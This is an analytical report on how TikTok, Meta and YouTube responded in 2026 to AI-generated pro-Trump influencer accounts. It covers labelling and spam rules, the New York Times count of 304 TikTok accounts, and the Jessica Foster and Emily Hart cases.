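# How TikTok, Meta and YouTube responded to AI-generated pro-Trump influencer accounts in 2026

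## The accounts and the rules that applied to them in spring 2026

In early 2026, journalists and researchers found hundreds of social media accounts on which good-looking young men and women praised President Donald Trump, attacked his opponents and asked viewers to follow them. Unknown operators had created these characters with AI image and video generators. The accounts ran on TikTok, Meta's Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube. They appeared in the run-up to the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, with control of Congress at stake.

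The New York Times counted the most accounts, 304 on TikTok alone, and the accounts it reviewed carried no notice that the people in them were artificial. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at Alethea, a company that investigates digital threats, found nine on YouTube, according to *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times report.

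People who looked into the accounts disagreed about their purpose. TikTok attributed those on its platform to spammers seeking engagement. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, thought the flood of videos "seems geared to give a false sense of a majority opinion". Daniel Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue lab, told the news agency AFP that many of the accounts had commercial goals and were "using politics as a means rather than an end", as The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) reported. The motive matters because the platforms had separate rules for spam and political manipulation, and an account can break just one of them.

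### How an AI avatar account works

An AI avatar account is a social media account whose featured person is AI-generated. The character needs to look the same in every post, which image generators used to be bad at. They can now keep one invented face consistent across many photos and clips, including ones that show it beside real politicians. *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026), a Washington Post article published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the technique in its coverage of Jessica Foster, an invented soldier with more than a million Instagram followers.

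The most detailed description of the daily routine comes from "Sam", a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who ran an account for an invented nurse called Emily Hart. In KQED's podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, he explained that he planned the character with Google's chatbot, Gemini. Its advice was to give her a personality, since followers who feel a connection to a character are more likely to pay for something later. He gave her a job, a home town and a taste for ice fishing, and began posting in January. The first private messages came from older men who supported Trump, and Sam soon made Emily a Trump supporter too.

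After that, the work took Sam between 30 minutes and an hour a day. He generated a picture and added a caption about guns, immigration or abortion. He didn't believe any of the captions, but he found that more divisive ones drew more engagement. Emily's red MAGA cap covered the generator's mistakes with hair, and the sunglasses she wore indoors and at night covered her eyes. Sam mostly used still pictures because the videos looked less convincing. His use of still pictures matters for Meta's labelling rule.

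Sam also manipulated Instagram's recommendation system. In some clips he showed a picture of Emily in a swimsuit for a fraction of a second, so viewers replayed the clip several times to catch it. The system counted replays in a clip's favour, and Sam said that posts that would normally have had 200 or 300 views got tens of thousands. He reached his first 1,000 followers in three weeks and 14,000 about a week later.

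The account earned him money through Fanvue, a subscription site that permits AI models, and not on Instagram itself. He used it to send followers to Fanvue, where they paid for explicit pictures and tipped for replies. Other operators sell goods. The Star reported that AFP had found a pro-Trump avatar on Instagram whose profile linked to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500.

Sam ran one character by hand, but many of the TikTok accounts appear to be mass-produced, with the same faces and ungrammatical captions repeated across accounts. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, a startup that deploys synthetic influencers in bulk for advertisers, told the Times that each post probably costs $1 to $3 to generate. At that price, an operator can profit from the few accounts that become popular even if most fail.

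### The three companies and their rulebooks

A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, took over TikTok's US service on January 22, 2026. A 2024 federal law had required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app or see it banned. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX each hold 15 per cent of the new company, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The joint venture is in charge of content moderation for American users.

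TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the joint venture filed with the state's attorney general on April 1, records new terms of service from the day of the handover. It records no change since the company's previous report to the Community Guidelines, which govern what people may post. The guidelines that TikTok applied to avatar accounts in April therefore dated from the second half of 2025.

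Meta spreads its rules over many pages, several undated. Its *Community Standards* cover every type of content, "including AI-generated content". The sections relevant to avatar accounts are *Spam*, *Inauthentic Behavior* and *Account Integrity*. Meta also has a help page on AI labels, which it updated around mid-February 2026. YouTube has Community Guidelines and, since March 2024, has separately required creators to disclose realistic synthetic content.

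| Matter | TikTok | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI content | TikTok required a label on realistic-looking scenes or people, in images, video or audio. Text of late 2025, filed April 1, 2026. | Meta required a label on photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not on images. Text of about mid-February 2026. | YouTube required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. In force since March 2024. |
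| Spam and fake accounts | TikTok banned automated running of many accounts, repetitive posting, and posing as a fake person in order to mislead. Same text. | Meta banned very frequent posting, bought engagement and trade in accounts. Undated. Meta could also disable accounts with close links to a violating network. Copy of March 2026. | YouTube banned spam, deceptive practices, fake engagement and impersonation. Standing policies without a single date. |
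| Covert influence operations | TikTok banned networks that mislead people and try to influence public discussion. Same text. | Meta banned coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for sophisticated networks built on false identities. Undated, with the opening wording in place by March 2026. | Google closed channels that it tied to coordinated influence operations and listed them in a regular bulletin. Standing practice. |
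| Political content | TikTok banned all paid political promotion and false information about voting. Same text. | Meta announced the end of US fact-checking and the return of political recommendations in January 2025. | YouTube banned false voting information and false claims about who may stand. It has allowed false fraud claims about past US presidential elections since June 2023. |

### Two routes to an AI label

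An AI label is a notice on a post or profile that AI made or altered the content. The label is added when the account holder declares the use of AI, which is called self-disclosure, or when the platform detects it.

Detection depends mostly on signals that the generator leaves in the file. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed record of origin to a picture or video. When someone uploads the file, the platform's software reads the record and adds the label. TikTok does this and says it was the first social media or video platform to do so. A watermark serves a similar purpose, using a pattern within the picture or sound that the right detector can find but people do not notice.

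Some generators add no signal. A record attached to a file is also easily lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many programs drop it when they save a copy. Watermarks are harder to lose, but a platform needs the matching detector to find them. If there is no signal and the account holder doesn't disclose the use of AI, the post looks like any other. Meta acknowledges this limit on its help page: "Not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it."

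Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 360 million labelled items that users saw on Facebook, and more than 330 million on Instagram, during 29 days of October 2024. Meta did not estimate how much AI content went unlabelled in the same period, so these figures don't show what share of AI content was labelled.

Meta requires a declaration for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, and may penalise people who leave it out. It doesn't require one for still images, although its systems may add a label if they detect a signal that an image was AI-generated. The difference appears to date from early 2024, when Meta was planning its labels and expected to be able to read such signals in images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. Makers of video and audio tools had not widely adopted these signals, as PhoneArena's *Meta will begin to label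 AI-generated content across Facebook, Instagram, and Threads* reported, so Meta asked users to declare video and audio themselves.

That division of labour may have been sensible for the tools of 2024, but it left a large gap for avatar accounts. Most of Sam's posts were stills, which he did not have to declare. In April Meta told the Times that it requires users to disclose AI use in posts with "photorealistic content". That requirement, at least as the newspaper paraphrased it, is broader than the rule on Meta's help page. Instagram tightened its label rules later in the year.

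Meta's advertising rules already covered invented people. Advertisers must disclose an AI-made "realistic-looking person that does not exist" in any ad about politics, elections or social issues on Facebook or Instagram, according to Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose if social or political ads are digitally created*. Meta confirms on a separate help page for advertisers that the rule covers images. An AI-made photograph of a woman urging people to vote for Trump thus needed a disclosure if someone paid to promote it, but not if an account simply posted it.

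TikTok's rule had no such gap, since it covered realistic-looking people in any medium. If a creator left the label off, TikTok could remove the post, restrict it or add the label itself, depending on the harm the post might do. YouTube's rule is harder to apply. It gives three main examples: a real person who appears to say something they never said, altered footage of a real event or place, and a realistic scene that never happened. The examples don't mention an invented presenter who talks to the camera. The third arguably covers her, but a creator could read it narrowly.

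Self-disclosure also relies on the person with the most to lose from it, which better drafting of the rules cannot fix. Sam left Emily's Instagram account unlabelled. On Fanvue he did tell paying subscribers that she was artificial, and two or three replied that they had guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump. A label might therefore have lost him fewer customers than expected. But people who had already paid are an unusual group, and their replies are weak evidence of how the thousands who only scrolled past would have reacted.

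### Spam, fake people and covert influence

A missing label is a violation in a single post, but the rules on spam and fake accounts cover how someone runs one or many accounts. Judging an account by that overall pattern is called account-level enforcement, and it is well suited to mass-produced avatars. TikTok bans the use of automation "to run many accounts or send repetitive content", and identical captions under a dozen different faces are decent evidence of that. The company uses software to search for near-copies of known violations and to examine how people operate their accounts. It reported that automated tools stopped more than two billion spam accounts from being created in 2024.

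TikTok can also apply a milder sanction, which is to leave a post up but make it ineligible for recommendation in the For You feed, where most people who don't follow the account would come across it. Posts that trick viewers into raising engagement are ineligible, including those that offer "false incentives" for following. One avatar in AFP's report asked Trump voters to identify themselves in the comments and promised each of them "a new follower from Texas", which looks very close to what the rule describes.

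A single avatar run by hand is a harder case, and the companies' rules differ. TikTok forbids "pretending to be a fake person or organization with the goal of misleading people". A single account can break that rule, even if its motive is financial. Meta defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of assets, its word for accounts, pages and groups, under common control. Its spam standard deals with very high posting frequencies, with some room to act at lower ones when posts are repetitive or there are other signs of inauthenticity. Neither rule clearly covers someone who posts a picture or two of the same invented nurse each day. Facebook asks people to use their everyday name, but Instagram never has. Meta also reserves the right to disable any account that shows "a clear violating purpose", a phrase too vague to explain most of the many cases it could cover.

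Covert influence operations are coordinated efforts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. Under TikTok's definition, a network of accounts must work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems, and it must "try to strategically influence public discussion". TikTok's examples include accounts that secretly coordinate to promote a candidate. A cluster of linked avatars who all tell viewers to back Trump appears to fit, but the classification also depends on the operator's aim. If the aim was to collect followers and sell them something, TikTok could treat the cluster as spam instead.

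An earlier version of Meta's standard had a similar test, applying the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" only to operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current text drops that condition and covers sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. A copy of Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* shows that the new opening was in place by March 2026. Under this wording, a purely commercial network of avatars could qualify if it was sophisticated enough, and Meta would not have to prove a political aim.

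The rewrite also dropped a separate ban on networks that deceive users about how popular some content is, or about the purpose of an account and who controls it. The current list mentions only deception about identity or origin, evasion of enforcement and misuse of Meta's reporting tools. False popularity was what worried Yoon, who spoke of "an illusion of a consensus". Under this list, Meta could still act against a network that faked popular support, but only on the grounds that the people in it were fake.

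Experts told the Times that it was difficult to know whether a hired content farm, a foreign operation or somebody's experiment was behind the accounts. The platforms hold login records and device data that could narrow down the possibilities. Outside researchers can see the political messages and the signs of coordination, but they have to rely on what a company tells them about the motive.

### Rules on political content

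None of the three platforms prohibited praising Trump, and their rules on political content did not prohibit doing so in bulk. Those rules covered payment, false claims and how widely posts could spread.

TikTok's rules were the strictest about payment. TikTok bans paid political advertising, disclosed or not, and the ban extends to creators who take money for political posts. It removes suspected cases from the For You feed. An operator paid by a campaign would have broken this ban, but one who sold caps to the same avatar's followers would not. Lakhani told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached Doublespeed, that it had turned them down, and that other companies were taking such contracts. The Republican National Committee said it had nothing to do with the accounts. A video doesn't show whether someone was paid to post it, so TikTok would need other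 evidence of payment.

TikTok's AI rules also contain a line that might have applied whether or not anyone paid. Even with a label, AI content may not mislead people about "a political endorsement or condemnation that never happened". TikTok probably had endorsements by real people in mind, since the neighbouring examples concern fake news reports, crisis events and public figures, but an endorsement from a woman who does not exist also never happened, in one sense.

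Meta had moved towards looser rules. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. BusinessGhana's *Meta to crackdown on 'unoriginal' content* also describes this change. Fact-checkers had mainly dealt with false claims, and a statement such as "I love Trump" can't be fact-checked. But they had also been able to rate a picture or video as altered, which led Meta to show it to fewer people, and they could no longer do this in the United States.

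The other half of Meta's announcement probably mattered more to avatar accounts. Since early 2024, Instagram and Threads had by default not recommended political posts from accounts a user did not follow. Meta began recommending such posts again. A new account has no followers, so it depends on recommendations. By 2026, political trappings made the pictures more likely to appear in people's feeds, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in a passage on the research of Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University.

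YouTube's election rules applied even less to invented supporters. They banned false information about how and when to vote, false claims about whether a candidate was eligible, and incitement to interfere with an election. A fictional presenter could express strong opinions on Iran without breaking them. When the Times asked about the channels, YouTube did not mention elections and said it was terminating those that violated its policies on spam and deceptive practices.

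### What the law required, and what Senator Warner asked for

No US federal law required social media companies to label AI content or remove accounts of invented people, and Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. The Take It Down Act of 2025 does require platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the subject's consent. But it protects identifiable people, so it does not cover images of Emily Hart, who is invented.

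State laws focused on deepfakes, AI-made media in which a real person appears to say or do something that never happened. By early 2026 more than half of the states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of them protect candidates, often only in a set period before the vote, and apply to whoever makes or spreads the material. California also required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, but a federal judge struck that law down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230. Most of these state laws would not have covered an avatar who says she supports Trump, because she does not fake a candidate's words. New York passed a law on invented people that took effect in June 2026. It covers synthetic performers in advertisements and makes the advertiser responsible for complying.

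California's AB 587, the law behind TikTok's April filing, originally required companies to describe how they handle categories such as disinformation and foreign political interference. A federal appeals court found that requirement unconstitutional in 2024, and TikTok left those descriptions out of its filing. Starting in 2027, another California law will require large platforms to read and display the data in files that shows their origin.

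On March 16, 2026, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to technology executives, including the heads of Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva (Warner, 2026). He wrote that the industry's voluntary pledges and a "patchwork of state laws" were some of the only meaningful protections against manipulated media before the midterms. He asked companies that make AI generators to attach Content Credentials and visible watermarks to everything their products create, and to hold resellers to the same terms.

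Warner's list of requests to social media platforms was longer. He wanted them to enforce clear rules on generated media, consider requiring visible markers, and screen uploads for credentials and watermarks. He also asked for a public database of AI media that had broken their rules, which would have let outsiders check a company's account of what it removed. Much of the letter covers how victims can report impersonation and how platforms should find impersonation campaigns and warn the people they target. His examples, both from 2024, were aimed at real people. One was an effort, attributed to Russia, to smear a vice-presidential candidate, and the other was a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice.

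In the request most relevant to the avatar accounts, Warner urged platforms to build or buy tools to detect AI media that lacked credentials or a watermark, and to share their methods with one another. If the platforms had done this well, they could have labeled a picture of Emily Hart even with no signal in the file and no disclosure from Sam. The letter asked for public commitments but set no deadline or penalty.

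## TikTok and the 304 accounts found by the New York Times

The New York Times began tracking AI-made pro-Trump videos on TikTok in January 2026 and published its findings on April 17 in an article by Tiffany Hsu. By then it had found at least 304 accounts posting them. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than half a million views. None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed carried the AI label that TikTok's guidelines required.

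The dozen accounts from Purdue's GRAIL lab and Alethea's nine added little to that number, but people with no research budget were also noticing such accounts. Bart Fish, a designer, wrote on LinkedIn that he had found a growing number of them on TikTok, and a newsletter writer who read his post spent an evening looking for more. Tynan Files' *Attack of the AI Bimbots* describes the resulting clips, in which young women, mostly blonde and mostly in cars, look at the camera for about three seconds while a slogan covers the picture and a country or heavy metal song plays. Each account had fewer than 20 clips.

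### What the number 304 leaves out

The count is a minimum, and some of the accounts in it had already disappeared when the article came out. The Times gave figures for the most popular accounts and posts but no total or average, so the accounts' combined reach is hard to estimate. If one account in ten had a single post with half a million views, those posts alone would add up to about 15 million views. The published figures would also fit a case where only three or four accounts had such a post and the rest had almost no audience, and the total could then be a tenth of that.

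View counts are also a poor measure of how many voters saw the videos. One person can watch a clip several times, and researchers told the Times that bots may have inflated the engagement. Some of the avatars followed one another, so part of their following was artificial. The Times had no figures on how many viewers lived in the United States.

The count also doesn't show how many people ran the accounts. All 304 could be the work of one person with the right software, or of a hundred people who had bought the same guide to making money on TikTok. The same faces turned up on several accounts, so the count doesn't show the number of invented characters either.

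TikTok's feed shows people more of what they have watched, and the newsletter writer complained that one evening of searching had flooded the feed with avatars. This helps a reporter find more of these accounts, but it also makes the reporter's feed very different from that of an ordinary user, who may have seen one avatar a week or none.

### Signs that the accounts were linked

The Times opened its article with three videos. A blonde stands with a group of women at a racetrack, a brunette is at a stadium and a redhead is at a basketball court. All three women say "If you support Trump, you just made a friend", and their posts have the same caption, including the missing space after a comma: "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!"

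At least 13 accounts had the same ungrammatical sentence in their profiles. Clusters of accounts shared profile pictures and sound effects. A blonde in braids on a farm at golden hour appeared on more than one account, as did a woman in a purple top who uses a wheelchair and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. During one week in spring, ten accounts posted videos of women in military fatigues who told anyone offended by the message to keep scrolling and asked everyone else to follow. The Times noted that all ten paused unnaturally in the same places.

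Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A shared sound effect proves little because TikTok lets people reuse the sound from someone else's video. People also copy scripts that work. A repeated typing error is better evidence because it suggests the caption was copied and pasted; someone retyping it would probably have fixed the error or made a different one. The shared characters are harder to explain by imitation, unless people were downloading and reposting one another's videos, which does happen on TikTok. Together, the matches make it very likely that some of the accounts had a common operator or supplier. They don't show that all 304 did, and the Times described "several clusters" rather than one network.

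The Times began following one account in early February, just after it started posting. At first, its avatar was a brunette with brown eyes who sat in a car. Over 37 videos, her appearance changed six times, and her hair turned blond and her eyes blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, suggested that some operators might be making small changes to their avatars to target particular audiences.

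The software may also explain the changes in the avatars' appearance. The newsletter writer had seen other avatars whose looks shifted from clip to clip, and blamed software that could not produce the same woman twice. By 2026, better generators could keep a face consistent, as Jessica Foster's showed, but a low-budget operation may not have used them or cared about consistency. Even if the changes were deliberate, they wouldn't reveal the motive, because someone selling face cream would have the same reason to test blue eyes against brown as someone trying to win votes.

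The most helpful evidence would be when and where each account was created. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information online, had similar evidence for 34 anonymous TikTok accounts posting about Hungary's election in 2026. Twenty-two had been set up within two days in January, which NewsGuard took as a sign of careful coordination, though it could not definitively trace who was responsible. For the American avatars, the Times could say only that the first visible video on nearly all the accounts was less than a year old. The accounts themselves could be older, because an operator can buy an old account and delete everything on it.

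The language of the posts suggests that at least some operators were not native English speakers. Most of the avatars claimed to live in American states, yet they called Trump their favourite "presidont" and promised to keep "sharing you the truth". These errors are fairly good evidence that the operators were abroad, but only weak evidence that a government employed them, since operators abroad could also be working for money, as Sam was when he ran the Emily Hart persona from India.

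### The avatar that Trump reposted

One of the avatars, a woman with platinum blond hair, reached a far larger audience than she had on TikTok. She spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her account's first two videos, posted on January 15, 2026, and with an American accent the next day.

On the night of January 28, Trump posted 56 times in an hour on Truth Social, according to California governor Gavin Newsom's press office. The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree* reports that one post was an AI-generated video of a blonde newscaster claiming that Newsom is being "pushed to resign" over a scheme to launder drug money for Mexican cartels. There was no evidence for any of this, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts 56 Times in One Hour, Targeting Newsom With False Claims* reported. Newsom's office replied on X: "The AI robot is lying. Governor Newsom is not Pablo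 Escobar."

The Daily Beast did not say where the video had come from, and the Times did not give the date of the repost. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the newscaster and the platinum blond avatar are the same character. Both were blonde and AI-generated, both made unfounded allegations about Newsom, and Trump shared both on his own account. The Star's AFP report also says the platinum blonde appeared on Truth Social and describes her claims as corruption allegations. If the two are the same, Trump shared a video from the account 13 days after it posted its first one.

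Trump had 11.6 million followers on Truth Social at the time. The avatar had just over 51,000 on TikTok by April, and some of those may have found her because of his repost. So the best-known post from any of the 304 accounts got much of its potential audience from Truth Social, where TikTok's rules don't apply and Trump didn't need its recommendation system to reach people. Deleting the original from TikTok would not have removed the copy on Truth Social.

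In an earlier case, in July 2025, Trump posted an AI video of Barack Obama being arrested in the Oval Office, with a watermark that led back to a TikTok account. That account had about 8,000 followers, compared with Trump's 10.5 million, according to the German broadcaster DW. When a reporter asked about a different AI video that autumn, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said Trump "likes to repost things that he sees other people post", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. There is no sign that Trump or his staff knew who ran the avatar's account or were involved with it.

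It is unclear what happened to the account, the only avatar with a presidential endorsement. The Times wrote about its followers in the present tense, which suggests that it was still online shortly before April 17, eleven weeks after the repost. The newspaper treated it as one of the accounts it had found, so TikTok's promise to remove them presumably covered it. But neither the Times nor AFP published its name, which makes this difficult to check, and TikTok does not appear to have commented on it specifically.

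### TikTok's reply

TikTok told the Times that it had carefully reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that spammers seeking engagement were behind them, and called this "an unfortunate regular occurrence across phones and social media". It was removing the accounts. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran a shorter version of Hsu's article that left out TikTok's reply.

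TikTok said it would take down the whole list of accounts, and it did not defend them as political speech or ask for more time. It judged whole accounts rather than individual posts.

In its reply, as the newspaper reported it, TikTok did not explain why its search for near-copies had missed accounts with identical captions. It also did not mention labels, although the unlabelled videos broke its AI rules whatever the operator's motive. Either the generators had left no signals in the files, the operators had removed them, or TikTok's software had failed to act on them, and each problem would need a different fix.

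### Did the accounts come down?

TikTok's last known statement about the 304 accounts as a group was that it was "in the process of removing" them. The company has not publicly confirmed that it finished, and the Times does not seem to have published a second count.

The disappearances that the Times had already noticed don't establish that TikTok removed the accounts, since operators can also delete their own. The same uncertainty arose in Moldova, where TikTok videos calling for anti-government protests vanished after police and journalists exposed the accounts behind them. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) leaves open whether TikTok removed the posts or the account holders deleted or restricted them.

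The problem may have continued after the promise. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cited the TikTok account @perezfernandaus as an example. It described Jessica Foster's Instagram account as deleted but did not say the same of @perezfernandaus. On May 11, more than three weeks after the Times article, an AFP report in The Star cited other pro-Trump avatars on TikTok, including a teenage girl shown on a beach in a video with the words "Trump is the future of America". AFP did not say whether these accounts were on the Times's list. They could have been accounts from the list that were still up, replacements, or accounts that nobody had reported.

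TikTok's general statistics are too broad to show how it responded to the 304 accounts. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the United States between April and June, and 304 accounts would be about 0.002 per cent of that total.

### A verdict without published evidence

So far as the article shows, TikTok gave the Times its conclusion but no information that would let an outsider check it. It did not say how many operators it had found, which countries they logged in from, or whether they had made any money.

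The company does publish such details for covert influence operations. In May 2024 it announced that it would report its removals of influence campaigns separately from its quarterly totals, and a spokesperson said the reports might come out closer to the time of each removal, according to The Boston Globe (2024). The new format included a profile of every network, with its size and impact. MediaPost's *TikTok Expands State-Affiliated Media Policies, Issues Updated Transparency Report* gives the totals for the first four months of that year as 15 operations and 3,001 accounts, or about 200 accounts per operation. In September 2025 TikTok (2025) was still referring to monthly disclosures about influence operations.

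If TikTok had put the 304 accounts in that category as a single network, the network would have been larger than the average one from early 2024, and TikTok would usually have profiled it separately. TikTok instead classified the accounts as spam and counted them in a total with millions of others.

There are decent reasons for treating spam this way. Nobody would read 14.6 million case reports, and a detailed account of how TikTok caught one spammer would help the next. But how TikTok categorizes accounts determines how much the public learns about them, and TikTok alone makes that decision, using data only it has. This hardly matters for an ordinary spam ring, but these accounts were promoting a president's cause in an election year, one of them had reached the president, and a national newspaper had asked about them. A short summary of the evidence, with the number of operators and their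 approximate locations, would have taken TikTok little effort.

### How well the spam finding holds up

Much of what the Times saw supports TikTok's position. Many of the avatars asked for follows and comments more insistently than they argued for anything. Some of the accounts looked like romance scams. Others sold hair removal cream or tours of China, and posted about sport, religion and celebrity news between political posts. This suggests spammers trying to make money, since a propagandist would have little reason to advertise tours of China to Trump voters. Daniel Schiff's view of the accounts that GRAIL had tracked also supports TikTok's position.

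The Times, however, judged that many of the accounts "seemed intent on manipulating the audience's political opinion". It did not explain in its article how it distinguished these accounts from the rest, which would have been difficult from the outside. An account set up to sell something often spends its first weeks posting only material that attracts followers. If that material is praise for Trump, the account will look purely political until its first advertisement appears.

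Under TikTok's definition of a covert influence operation, the remaining disagreement is about the accounts' aim. The matching captions and recurring faces are strong evidence that the accounts in some clusters worked together, and nobody disputes that they misled people. TikTok could look for signs of their aim that reporters can't see, such as logins from the same devices as a known propaganda network, so its statement that it found none deserves some weight.

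"Zero indication" is a strong claim, and it deserves less weight as a statement about every one of the 304 accounts. The list came from a newspaper's search, and the accounts were linked by their pro-Trump AI videos. This mixed group included apparent romance scams, shops and accounts with nothing visible to sell, and there is no reason to expect one explanation for all of them. A hired contractor would also be easy to miss. Doublespeed's Zuhair Lakhani says such contractors exist, and if a marketing firm ran avatars for a campaign one month and for a skin cream the next, its login records would probably resemble those of any other marketing firm.

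TikTok called the accounts a regular occurrence, while Eric Nelson, the Alethea analyst, told the Times, "This really is the first time I have seen something like this." Both descriptions can be right. Spam farms and fake Trump supporters are routine. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts* describes an earlier group of 17 accounts that posed as young pro-Trump American women, using photographs stolen from real women, including a Danish fashion influencer. Someone had edited a MAGA logo onto her red cap without reversing the letters, which should run backwards in a selfie. Stolen photographs limit an operation because the real woman may complain and investigators can find the original. With generated faces, an operator can create any number of personas, and there is no real woman to complain.

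Andrew Yoon's worry about a false sense of majority opinion applies whatever the motive behind the accounts. Someone who scrolls past six friendly strangers in red caps can't tell that all six exist to sell hair removal cream. They make Trump look as popular with people like these as they would if a campaign had paid for them. The impression may be stronger, since a spammer tests what holds attention and doesn't answer to a candidate. Researchers who read the comments told the Times that many users seemed to take the avatars for real people, though some of the commenters may have been bots.

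On the night of the Newsom video, Trump also shared a false report that Walmart was closing most of its California stores. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) found that the report came from a YouTube channel that produced AI videos about companies fleeing the state. YouTube's spam rules cover channels of this type. Most such videos are made to earn advertising money, but the governor's staff still had to spend time denying the story.

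Nobody has measured how much the avatars changed anyone's mind. The Times wrote that AI can meaningfully shift voters' opinions, and one expert described the approach as "spray mode" instead of precision. That description is plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the method worked. People whose feeds are full of pro-Trump avatars have probably been watching pro-Trump videos already. For them, the more likely effects are greater enthusiasm and an inflated sense of how many people agree, which are harder to detect than a changed vote.

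TikTok may well have been right about why most of the accounts existed, and the researchers about what the accounts did. Calling the accounts spam doesn't address whether they had a political effect, and even if they did, that wouldn't show there was a political plot behind them.

### No similar network on the left

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a comparable set of left-leaning avatars. The newsletter writer searched for an evening and found only one that seemed progressive. The writer suspected it was a fake meant to anger conservatives, but offered little evidence.

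Some AI content was hostile to Trump. AFP described a Facebook page that showed him on a tricycle in grubby clothes, or running from a mob with swords. This content ridiculed a real politician rather than inventing ordinary people who opposed him, and few viewers would mistake it for a photograph.

The Times set out to track pro-Trump videos, and a feed trained on those is poorly suited to finding left-wing ones. The imbalance was probably still real, because several people who looked for a left-wing network failed to find one, and one as large as 304 accounts would have been hard to miss entirely.

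The imbalance could reflect a political operation that wanted to help Trump, or spammers who had learned that one side responds better. The researchers thought that conservative voters made an attractive target because Trump and his circle had accustomed them to memes and deepfakes. Spammers also copy one another, so an early success with MAGA avatars could have led to hundreds more without anyone testing avatars that supported the other side. Whatever the motive, only one party benefited from any illusion of popularity the accounts created.

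### What the accounts might have cost

By a rough calculation, such an operation needs little money. The Times gave the number of videos for only one account, the one with the changing avatar, which had posted 37. If all 304 accounts had posted that many, which is an assumption, they would have produced 11,248 videos. At Lakhani's figure of $1 to $3 a post, those videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000.

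The true figure could easily be lower. The accounts in the newsletter had fewer than 20 clips each, and at 20 clips per account the total falls to between about $6,000 and $18,000. Operators also put new slogans over old clips, which costs almost nothing. But the figure could also be higher, because Lakhani's estimate covers generating a post and may leave out phones, accounts and labor. He also runs Doublespeed, a company that sells this kind of service and advertises its low cost. It claims that one person can now replace a 30-person creative team for a tenth of the $40,000 it used to cost.

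At 37 posts, each account would have cost between $37 and $111, which a spammer could recover with a handful of sales. All 304 would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000. A political consultant, a foreign intelligence service or an enthusiast with some savings could afford that, so the cost doesn't help identify who was responsible. It does limit what removal can achieve, because anyone who lost the entire set in April could have replaced it for the same amount well before November. TikTok said in July that it would test a way of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

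## Jessica Foster and Emily Hart on Instagram and Facebook

TikTok faced hundreds of small accounts, while the best-known case at Meta was a single account, that of Jessica Foster, the invented soldier, which had more than a million Instagram followers by March 2026. The avatar whose video Trump reposted had about one-twentieth as many on TikTok. Emily Hart, the invented nurse, had around 15,000 Instagram followers at her peak, according to her creator. Instagram banned Hart's account in February and left Foster's up until the second half of March.

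### Jessica Foster's first fifteen weeks

Sources disagree about when Foster's account began. The Washington Post's article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, dates her first video to Thanksgiving, November 27, 2025. In the Fast Company article *Post-truth and beyond*, Diaz (2026) writes that the profile went live on December 14. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) notes the conflict and uses the earlier date. November is more likely because the Post describes a specific video from that day.

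In that video Foster sat beneath an American flag in a tight shirt, and the caption asked every "straight guy that likes a American army girl" to comment. More than 50 photos and videos followed. Some showed her with Trump, Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky, and on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran. Others showed her having pillow fights with other female soldiers and displaying her feet. By March 11, 104 days after the first video, the account had a million followers, an average gain of about 9,600 a day.

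Some of that growth may have come from football. The operator posted fake pictures of Foster with Trump and Lionel Messi at a White House reception for the Inter Miami team. Sports outlets in Spain and Latin America covered the pictures, and television and national newspapers then covered them too. Diaz, who wrote the Fast Company article, first came across Foster in the Spanish sports press. A Brazilian transport official with a verified account liked most of her photos. Many of the million followers may therefore have been unable to vote in the midterms, though nobody has published a breakdown by country.

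The operator made money through OnlyFans, a subscription site that Foster's Instagram profile sent people to. The operator mostly sold pictures of feet there, and one post could bring in over $100 in tips. The Daily Beast found that every subscriber saw a profile that placed her 2.9 miles away.

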